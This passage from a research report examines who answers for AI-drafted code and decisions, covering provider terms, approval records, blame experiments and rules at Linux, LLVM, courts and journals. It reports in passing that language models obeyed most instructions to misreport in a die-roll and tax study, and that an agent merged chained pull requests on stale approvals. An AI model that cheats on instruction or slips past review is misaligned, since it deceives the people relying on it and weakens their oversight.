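Framer's arrangement leaves a better record than Bashi AI's in one respect. Teams get a message whenever an automatically approved change goes in, so they know no colleague reviewed it. If such a change caused harm, they could go directly to the people who turned the system on and set its limits. At the retailer, that would be the head of payments.

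### Terms that leave the checking to the user

When a product can approve changes, customers need to know whether its provider accepts any responsibility for the approvals. Farrag and Saber compared what providers promise in their contracts with what their products do. They collected 121 documents, including the documentation for GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

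They divided the work into nine events: assigning the task, planning, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event, they examined up to five aspects, which they call dimensions.

| Dimension | What they looked for |
|---|---|
| Authority | Who may act |
| Execution | Who acted, and under whose recorded identity |
| Verification | Who has to check, and whether work stops until they do |
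| Consequence | Whether the terms make the provider or the user responsible |
| Record | What evidence remains afterwards |

The clearest mismatch found was between Cursor's terms and its product. Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions and say that users bear all the risks of using them. Another clause makes users solely responsible for the effects of a feature that runs code without anyone confirming it. Neither clause mentions an agent that approves changes. Although the terms make evaluation the user's job, Cursor sells a product that evaluates a change and records the result as an approval.

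Farrag and Saber see no legal contradiction here. On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer who hands the evaluation to the provider's own product remains responsible for it, just as a nurse who delegates a task stays accountable for it. They object that the approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the judgement, so nobody can use it to check whether the customer did what the terms require.

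The terms also cap Cursor's total liability to a customer, as far as the law allows, at the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the previous six months. That would cover little of the cost of 4,000 refunds, although a company that has negotiated its own agreement with Cursor would need to check that agreement instead.

Other providers also put responsibility on the customer. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service*, which cover Devin, make the customer responsible for all uses of the service. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate AI output. They found no such duty in the three documents GitHub publishes for its volume customers, who are probably the heaviest users of agents. These customers may still have a duty to check under general law.

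None of the 18 policy documents assigns responsibility separately for reviewing, approving or merging. The documentation describes these events, but across all four tools and nine events, Farrag and Saber found no documented record showing that the user had done the check the terms require. The available records show actions, such as an approval or a merge.

The paper also found that the tools differ in whose name they put on an agent's work. Copilot's commits name the agent as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the person's account, with a label in the text.

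Claims that something is missing are easy to get wrong. Later readers overturned five of Farrag and Saber's eight other claims that providers had not documented something. A second reading of the documents confirmed their finding about missing records, but Farrag and Saber advise readers to keep those errors in mind. They also studied only what companies publish, which may differ from what teams do. Manji's study gives some independent support for the finding, because his company wanted a record of who had decided and could not find one in its own files.

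### What a useful record would hold

Proposals for better records start from the questions a forum would want to ask. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, suggests recording what the AI system proposed, its reasons and evidence, and who approved it. Manji's proposals are more specific, and most respond to something that went wrong at his company.

He would give each kind of agent its own account, so that its actions no longer appear under a person's name. On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the project also needs a rule that only approvals from a list of named people count toward merging a change. Agents could still comment. Only people should be able to alter the list or the rule.

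The person's decision also has to reach the record by a route that no agent can use. If an agent writes "approved on the technical lead's instructions", that is only the agent's claim. An approval from an account that only the lead controls is much better evidence that the lead approved it.

Each decision should refer to an exact version of the code. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks because the code had changed since the reviewer accepted it, but it did this only on branches that the company's rule covered. On other branches, an agent merged seven linked pull requests in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request in the chain, so six of the seven went through on approvals of earlier versions. The combined change still needed a fresh approval before it entered the main code.

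Finally, the team should state what an approval means. Linux contributors sign off their changes with a line that has a fixed meaning, and a firm could define its approvals the same way. For the refund draft, a better record might look like this.

| Question | What an ordinary approval shows | What a better record would show |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The engineer's account | The engineer, through an account no agent can use |
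| What did she accept? | One version of the code | The same version, with any condition entered as a request for changes |
| What did she check? | Nothing, unless she chose to comment | That she ran the code on late parcels and confirmed the starting date |
| What did the agent do? | Perhaps a label | Which session wrote the draft, and on whose instruction |
| Could anyone have avoided the rule? | Nothing | Every change to the rule, with its author and reason |

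Farrag and Saber mention the objection that a compulsory record of checking would show compliance rather than judgement. An engineer with 50 drafts to approve would soon paste the same sentence into all of them. A question about the particular change, such as which date starts the 30 days, is harder to answer by habit. Such questions also take longer to write and answer, so a firm would probably have to reserve them for changes that could do serious harm.

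Nobody yet knows how well this design works. Manji had not tested most of his proposals, and his agents were still using his account three days after the study ended. He plans to give them their own identities before the auditor arrives.

### What no record can prove

If the retailer had adopted all of this before the weekend, the record would show that the engineer approved the exact version that went live, from an account only she could use, and wrote that she had checked the starting date. The head of payments would know whom to ask and what the engineer had claimed. But the record would still not prove that she had read or understood the code.

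More detailed logging would not close this gap. The platform could record how long she had the file open, but she might have been on the phone. Her statement might be an agent's draft that she either glanced at or considered carefully before posting. As Farrag and Saber point out, approvals never recorded what a reviewer understood, even when people wrote all the code.

A good record makes it harder to give a false answer. If the engineer says that she tried the code on a late parcel, the head of payments can look for that test in the record, and not finding it would count against her. If she says that someone changed the code after she approved it, the head of payments can check which version she approved.

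Someone has to question her to find out what she understood. The head of payments could ask her to explain what the code does with a parcel that takes three weeks to arrive. By Monday, though, she will have heard about the faulty line, so a good explanation may only show what she has learned since Friday.

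## Whom people blame when a human and an AI fail together

The engineer's colleagues may blame her for the wrong refusals before anyone has questioned her. Whether she should answer for them depends on what she did and what her role required. Whom people actually blame is a separate, psychological question, and they may blame the wrong person.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, describe two ways people may misplace blame. They may blame someone who took every reasonable precaution, or they may blame the machine and excuse a person who was careless. Kneer and Christen build on John Danaher's argument that people want to punish somebody after a serious harm. If nobody deserves punishment, people may still want to punish whoever is available. A company could exploit this desire by steering blame towards the machine.

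### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names one of these errors after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over what it did.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The plane was an Airbus A330, in which the pilots' controls send commands to a computer that moves the surfaces steering the plane. Normally the computer overrides any command that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. If the computer loses data it needs, it switches to a mode called Alternate Law, in which the pilots fly without this protection.

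About an hour and a half into the flight, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The computer switched to Alternate Law, and two junior pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. To recover, he needed to push the nose down. The other tried to take over, but neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning restarted. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

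Elish argues that control had moved to the software long before this flight. Airbus pilots spend more time monitoring the computer than flying, and their manual skills fade. But a US regulation that has stayed the same for decades makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot also counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, so a handover that then goes badly is treated as the pilot's failure.

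French investigators blamed a combination of factors, including the design of the warnings, training and the crew's responses. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. CNN reported that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane, but not until the second half of its story.

In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal reached a very different conclusion. It convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it found no proof that their mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge on appeal said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the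 pilots' actions.

AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) points out that the judgment contradicts the public prosecutor's argument. The word "solely" also goes further than Elish does, since she thinks the pilots had enough information to react. Still, the judgment supports her main point that blaming the crew left out much of what caused the crash.

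Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. We should therefore expect moral crumple zones mainly soon after a well-publicised failure, if a visible person was in charge of a machine that seemed to work as designed.

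The retailer's engineer is in roughly this position on Monday, because her name is on the approval and the agent did what such agents normally do. Like the autopilot rules, terms that make the user responsible for checking an agent's work let the provider blame the reviewer for a faulty draft. But if the engineer had time to test the draft and the authority to refuse it, she had more control than the pilots did, and blaming her for a careless approval isn't unfair.

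### Sharing blame with an AI partner

Elish chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar in four experiments with 1,801 people from an online panel. Participants read about a team of two that processed bank loans. For half of them, the second member was an AI system. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, but participants weren't told which member had caused it.

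Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the team's first member, who was always human, was fully responsible. In some versions participants imagined being that person, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study | Person judged | Mistake | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 |
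| 2 | Another employee | Falsified financial information | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Another employee | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Participant | Loans too large to repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Another employee | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Participant | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human whose partner was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call small to fairly large. It was about as large for a filing error as for falsified finances.

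Participants who imagined working with a human colleague put slightly more than half of the responsibility on the colleague. With an AI partner this tendency shrank or reversed, though participants in the first study still put slightly more than half on the AI. People also disagreed more when the partner was an AI. For the falsified finances, their answers varied about twice as widely as with a human partner, so an average of 65 includes some people who mostly blamed the AI.

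Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI system as having less discretion because it works within limits set by others, so the human appears to be the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the second study, they asked participants how much autonomy each team member had. Participants rated the human as much more autonomous relative to an AI than relative to another human, and this difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility shifted. The results did not support two other explanations, since the effect did not depend on whether people felt AI threatened their self-worth or on how much of a mind they thought the AI had.

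The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified the blame. A stronger test would vary how much discretion the AI had and measure whether blame changed. The researchers did not preregister their plans, and they used only one setting.

The slider also let participants divide responsibility only between the two members of the team, so someone who thought the bank should answer for pairing its staff with a faulty system could not say so. Participants also could not blame one member more without blaming the other less. Kneer and Christen avoided this trade-off in an experiment based on Sparrow's example of the bombing of surrendering soldiers, by asking about the pilot and the commander on separate scales. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan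 and Germany judged the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or an AI system flew the plane.

### When people blame the machine

Other research has found that people are willing to blame machines. Kneer and Christen describe the evidence as mixed. In some experiments people judge an AI system less harshly than a human who did the same thing, and in others they judge it equally or more harshly. Much of this work treats the human and the machine as separate actors, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues put them in one team.

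In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to find the errors in up to five budgets or job descriptions. The documents were identical, but one group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee. Afterwards, the managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI system.

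Calling the AI an employee made no significant difference across all the managers. But among those whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts (23% of managers in the wider survey said theirs did), the label moved about 9 points of accountability away from the manager and added about 8 to the AI system. The managers' accuracy score for finding errors also fell by about 16%, and requests for someone else to review the documents rose from 50% to about 72%.

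In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the effect by comparing AI to a spreadsheet. People who make a mistake in a spreadsheet think of it as their own, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think Steve had made it. One manager the researchers interviewed said of an AI's errors, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

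We should treat the subgroup result with caution. If the subgroup was 23% of the 813 managers, only about 60 of its members saw each version of the experiment. Organisations that put agents on their org charts may also differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, although industry, company size and use of AI did not explain the result.

The two sets of experiments make different comparisons, so they conflict less than they seem to. Nyilasy and colleagues replaced a human partner with an AI, whereas Wiles and colleagues kept the AI and changed its title. Even when the AI was called an "employee", managers in the subgroup assigned about 42 points to themselves and about 27 to the AI. How much discretion people think the AI has could explain both results. People may see an AI with a job title and a place on the organization chart as having more authority of its own, and so leave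 more of the responsibility with it. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if people thought an AI had broad authority to decide.

If the retailer's head of payments introduced the agent as a new member of the team, the engineer might therefore check its drafts less carefully and later feel less responsible for what she missed, even though her duties as a reviewer would be the same.

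### Honesty when giving instructions

Blame tends to fall on the person closest to the failure, but someone else may have given the agent a bad instruction. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people behave when they give instructions. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one to six US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

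| Method of reporting | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated behaved much as participants had in the first. The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote rules, but the larger falls fit their theory. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine and avoid feeling like a liar, whereas someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the roll is a 2.

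Only one of the dial's seven settings was purely for accuracy, which may have made dishonesty look more common. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people on average wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and an AI agent to declare slightly less, 82.9%.

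The agents differed much more. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models obeyed about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the die-roll experiment. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about honesty was less effective. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current rates could be quite different. The results about how people give instructions do not depend on the model.

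The stakes were small, and nobody had a manager or colleague to consider, but the findings still matter for anyone who gives an agent a goal. The product manager at the retailer stated a specific, honest rule. Suppose she had instead asked the agent to cut the refund bill by a tenth, and it had written code that rejected valid claims. She could truthfully say she never asked for that. But a vague goal makes it easier to get a dishonest result without asking for one, so the forum should ask what she expected the agent to do and whether she ruled anything out.

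An employee given the same goal might have objected. If the agent does not, the retailer loses a check it may never have known it had, and the engineer is the first person who could object. Anyone who looks only at her approval would miss the instruction that caused the problem.

### What managers say about fault

Business leaders disagree on who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. The Wharton School asked more than 1,000 of them for its report *The Adaptive Advantage*, published in mid-October 2026. About a quarter each chose the employee using the AI, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

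This disagreement exists even though most of the firms involve a person in the decision. According to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article on the report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% of the managers surveyed said that a person must approve what the AI does before it takes effect, and 35% used AI only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17% let it work alone with monitoring or spot checks. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the report, said that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

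Even if everyone had chosen "the employee using the AI", the retailer would still have to decide whether that meant the product manager, who gave the agent its task, or the engineer, who approved its draft.

In a survey of IT executives, three in four expected their own department's leaders to be held responsible if an agent broke company policy, exposed data or harmed a customer, according to Estado de Minas' *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA* (2026). Fewer than half as many expected the vendor to be blamed. Nearly a quarter thought they would have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. Yet six in ten said IT had not formally approved most of the agents in their organisation.

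The two surveys asked different people different questions. The Wharton researchers asked who should be responsible, while the IT executives predicted who would be. Workato, which sells software for controlling AI agents, also paid for the second survey and benefits if executives are worried. But the executives' fear is reasonable if they expect to take the blame for agents that other departments installed without asking them.

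### Why the nearest person may be the wrong one

Nyilasy and colleagues changed only the partner in their scenarios, so they could show that the presence of an AI affected people's judgements. The Wharton survey shows that managers lack a shared expectation. But people may assign blame differently after a real failure. A participant who accepts 56% of the blame for an imaginary loan loses nothing by it. An employee whose job is at risk may argue harder, and a manager may have reasons to prefer one explanation to another. Real investigations also uncover facts that might change people's minds, such as who chose the order date and how many drafts the engineer had to review.

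Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the tendency to hold the human responsible might prevent responsibility gaps, but they warn that it could also lead to unfair blame. The risk of unfair blame seems more important than the benefit. Their participants knew nothing about which team member had made the mistake, so the extra blame cannot have reflected anything the human had done.

Even if an AI system cannot be responsible, it does not follow that the employee working with it bears all the responsibility. Some may belong to the bank that designed the process or the company that supplied the system, but participants could not assign any to either on the slider.

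Elish describes how quickly this can happen outside an experiment. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and that the car's automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Although the driver still had to explain why she was looking down, she could not have explained why the automatic braking was off.

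## What existing rules demand of the person or firm behind AI-drafted work

Rules can settle who must answer for a piece of work before anything goes wrong. Software projects, courts, journals and legislatures all have such rules, and several have written new ones since late 2025 because of AI. The rules differ on who must sign the work, what the signature asserts, whom the signer answers to, and what happens if the work turns out to be bad.

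### The Linux sign-off

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, carries a "Signed-off-by" line with a contributor's name and email address. By adding it, the contributor agrees to the terms of the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*. They certify that they wrote at least part of the code and may submit it under the project's licence, that they based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they received it from someone who had made the same certification and haven't changed it. They also accept that the record will be public and permanent.

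The kernel's maintainers introduced the certificate in the early 2000s, when the company SCO Group claimed that Linux used its code without permission. They wanted a record of who had submitted each change and assurance that the person had the right to submit it. The certificate therefore does not cover whether the code works. Someone at the retailer could truthfully sign off the refund change without knowing which date it used.

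The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a sign-off to a change, because only humans can legally certify what a sign-off states. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". According to the file's *History log*, the developer Sasha Levin wrote the first version on 23 December 2025, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, merged it on 10 February 2026. The document records a consensus that maintainers had reached at a meeting in 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Levin promised to write the consensus down but did not commit to enforcing it.

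The old certificate fits AI-written code awkwardly. A contributor who passes on an agent's code unchanged can't say that another person certified it, so they have to claim that they wrote part of it or based it on properly licensed work. It is unclear whether typing a request counts as writing part of the result. The Linux kernel project nevertheless considers the certificate adequate, and its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* points out that the same rules have already covered many contributions made with tools.

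Those guidelines also require contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, which the certificate does not. If they can't, they should not submit it. A maintainer may ask for a fuller explanation to check that the contributor understands how the code works, and may reject the change without detailed review if the contributor doesn't. The maintainers are therefore a forum in Bovens's sense, although their harshest sanction is usually to refuse the work.

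Reviewers promise much less than submitters, who answer for the change itself, because a reviewer answers only for an honest opinion of it. *Submitting patches*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that a reviewer who adds a "Reviewed-by" line states that they have examined the change, raised their concerns with the submitter, and believe it to be worthwhile and free of known serious problems. The statement expressly does not guarantee that the change will work. As a practical remedy for the problem of many hands, maintainers who alter someone's code before passing it on add a note describing the alteration, because it would be impolite to "make him endorse your bugs".

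The current version of *AI Coding Assistants* also contains instructions for AI systems. An assistant looking for bugs must try to reproduce any non-trivial bug it finds, write and test a fix, and state plainly what it could not test. It "must never send anything itself". If an assistant ignores these steps, the maintainers will have to raise this with the person who signed.

### Answering questions at LLVM

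LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, has an *AI Tool Use Policy* that allows contributors to use any tools they like, but they must read and review whatever a language model produces before they ask anyone else to. The contributor is always the author, is "fully accountable", and should be "able to answer questions about their work during review".

Reid Kleckner, who drafted the policy, explained this wording in the proposal *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*. An earlier draft relied on "owning the contribution", which he found vague. He replaced it with a duty to review the work and be ready for questions, so that no contributor would have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it". Another participant pointed out that a contributor might forward each question to a model and post its reply, which would waste even more of the reviewer's time. The policy discourages this too, on the grounds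 that passing feedback to a model doesn't help anyone learn.

A duty to answer questions is more useful than a declaration of full responsibility. Anyone can make the declaration, and nobody will test it until something has gone wrong. A reviewer can ask questions before the merge and refuse the change if the answers are poor. If the retailer had required this, someone would have had to explain on Friday how the new code treated a late parcel.

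On 16 January 2026, Kleckner closed the pull request that added the policy, *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* (2026). According to the LLVM message recorded with the change, the project had received a growing number of nuisance contributions made with language models during 2025, and it now wanted a human author to attest that each contribution was worth the time needed to review it.

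The policy calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. Before language models, maintainers often reviewed weak changes, partly because a person who had taken the trouble to write one might become a long-term contributor. Submitting a model's draft without reviewing it gives much less evidence of such interest, and the contributor has left others to check it. On this argument, the contributor wrongs the reviewers even if the code is correct.

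For the same reason, LLVM bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, including automated reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. A maintainer who thinks a change breaks the policy posts a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't improve the change enough, moderators can lock the conversation. One participant in the discussion of Kleckner's proposal observed that companies can dismiss staff who misuse AI, whereas an open project has to deal with the general public. Projects like LLVM therefore depend more on what they require before accepting a change.

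Neither project would have accepted the refund draft the way the retailer did. Both start with a person who submits the change and can explain it, and only then involve a reviewer. Nobody at the retailer did the submitter's job, since the product manager set the task but may not be able to read code, and the engineer saw the draft only as its reviewer.

### LLVM's one exception

LLVM does allow one bot to submit its own changes. Some LLVM users, mainly at Google, build it with Bazel, a tool that relies on files listing how the program's parts depend on each other. Other contributors don't have to keep these files up to date, so Google's engineers were repairing them by hand several times a day.

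*[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot* proposes a bot that repairs broken Bazel builds. The bot first tries a conventional repair tool. If that fails, it asks an AI agent for a fix, tests it by running the build, and tries again until the build succeeds or it reaches a limit. It then opens a pull request, which a person reviews and merges. The bot can change files in only one folder. In a trial on breakages from November and the first half of December 2025, it fixed about 85%, and more than 80% of its fixes were identical to the ones people had made.

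Some contributors objected. One asked, "Who owns that code?" Another suggested that the bot prepare the fix and a person submit it, which would have followed the general policy. The bot's supporters replied that copying the fix into a pull request by hand would not make anyone review it more carefully.

The LLVM Project Council approved the bot proposed in *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot* because people would still review its pull requests and "the relevant reviewers accept responsibility for those submissions". The council added that the decision was not a precedent. On 5 March 2026, Kleckner closed *Add exception to AI tool policy for Bazel build fixer*, the pull request that wrote the exception into the policy.

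LLVM's exception moves responsibility from the submitter to the reviewer, as the retailer's process does. But most of the bot's reviewers had asked for it and were already making the same repairs. A mistake can affect only people who use Bazel, and running the build shows whether the fix works. At the retailer, the head of payments decided that agents could edit refund code. A mistake there could affect any customer, and passing the tests did not show that the code used the right date. The retailer therefore can't cite LLVM's exception as evidence that making the reviewer responsible is enough.

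### Lawyers and invented citations

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one lawyer must sign every document filed for a client. By presenting it to the court, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it, and that the factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. Unlike the Linux certificate, this certification covers the substance of the work. It applies no matter who wrote the document, and senior lawyers have long signed what their juniors drafted.

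In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers supplied texts that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges whose names appeared on the false opinions. He said that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that lawyers had to make sure their filings were accurate. LoDuca's position was similar to that of an engineer who approves an agent's draft without reading it.

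Courts have continued to penalize lawyers for false citations in AI-drafted filings. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had written the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed it without reading the result closely. The court fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the decision, and sent a copy to the state bar. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. But it refused to make him pay the other side's costs, partly because their lawyers hadn't noticed the false quotations.

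A court can also demand an explanation. A federal judge who suspects a breach of Rule 11 can order the lawyer to show why the conduct did not break the rule, and must do so before imposing a penalty on the court's own initiative. The lawyer cannot avoid answering by withdrawing the document or offering to pay. In *Mata*, much of the penalty was for the bad answers the lawyers gave after the court started asking questions.

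Citations suit this approach because a lawyer can check within minutes whether a case exists. Checking whether a model has left out the best argument takes longer, and a judge would find the omission much harder to detect than a nonexistent case.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires each author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work and to make sure that questions about any part of it are properly investigated and resolved. The committee says journals should not list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, also says an AI tool cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright agreements.

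These reasons apply however much the AI system contributed, so the human authors have to answer for its contribution as well as their own, even if it produced the main idea and most of the text.

In mathematics, the dispute is mostly about credit. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

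An author's name on a paper has usually identified both who did the work and who will answer for it. With AI, these can be different. Listing Claude as the author may fairly describe who found a proof, but readers who find a mistake need someone else to ask. A company can be obliged to answer, though readers can't tell from its name alone who there understands the argument. Reserving credit for humans keeps someone answerable, but a person could then receive credit for an idea they did not have.

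When a computer has checked a proof, readers don't have to rely as much on the author's word. But somebody still has to explain whether the statement the computer checked is the one the paper describes, and whether the proof borrows from earlier work. The simplest solution may be for each paper to state separately what produced the result and which people will answer questions about it.

| Rule | Who must sign | What the signer asserts | Who can demand an answer | What happens on failure |
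|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | The human submitter | The right to submit the code; the guidelines add a duty to understand it | Maintainers | They reject the change |
| LLVM | A human contributor, as author | That they have read the change and it is worth reviewing | Reviewers and maintainers | They ask for justification, then may lock the conversation |
| Rule 11 | At least one lawyer | That the arguments and facts have a proper basis, after reasonable inquiry | The judge | The judge may order an explanation and impose a penalty |
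| Medical journals | Human authors | That they are accountable for all aspects of the work | Editors and readers | The journal may correct or retract the paper |

### Air Canada's chatbot

Customers rarely have a signature to rely on. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website when booking a flight after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*. Airline staff later said this was not allowed, and Moffatt asked for a partial refund.

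The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a status no AI system has in Canadian law. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

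Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its site gave the correct rule. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. AI providers make an argument similar to Air Canada's in their terms of service, which leave users to check the output. The argument is stronger against a business with engineers than against a passenger booking a flight to a funeral.

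Rivers found that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. According to Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man*, he awarded $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, roughly the difference between the two fares. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools. The decision has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, it did not come from a court. But its reasoning applies easily to the refund case, so the retailer could not defend itself to customers by saying that an agent had chosen the order date.

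Moffatt never found out why Air Canada's chatbot gave the wrong answer. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* observes that the airline made no effort to explain how the chatbot worked or what had gone wrong, and that this made it easy for the tribunal to find negligence. But nobody required the airline to explain, and an explanation from the people who ran the chatbot might well have cost more in staff time than the $812.02 the airline had to pay.

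### California's ban on blaming the machine

California has put part of the same principle into a statute, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The statute removes one defence but creates no new duty, so the claimant still has to establish a legal basis for the claim. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or firms. The law firm Baker Botts therefore overstates the statute's effect when it presents the law as a corollary of the 1979 IBM slide, one that moves accountability from computers to those who built, modified or deployed them.

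Suppose some of the retailer's customers in California sued both the retailer and the provider. Under the statute, neither could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But the provider could point to the engineer's quick approval, and the retailer could argue that the provider had exaggerated how reliable the agent was. The court would have to decide how to divide the blame among the people and firms involved.

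It also doesn't make either company explain itself to the customers. The customers' lawyers could demand documents and question witnesses in a lawsuit, but only if the case went that far, and few people would sue over one refused refund.

### The EU AI Act

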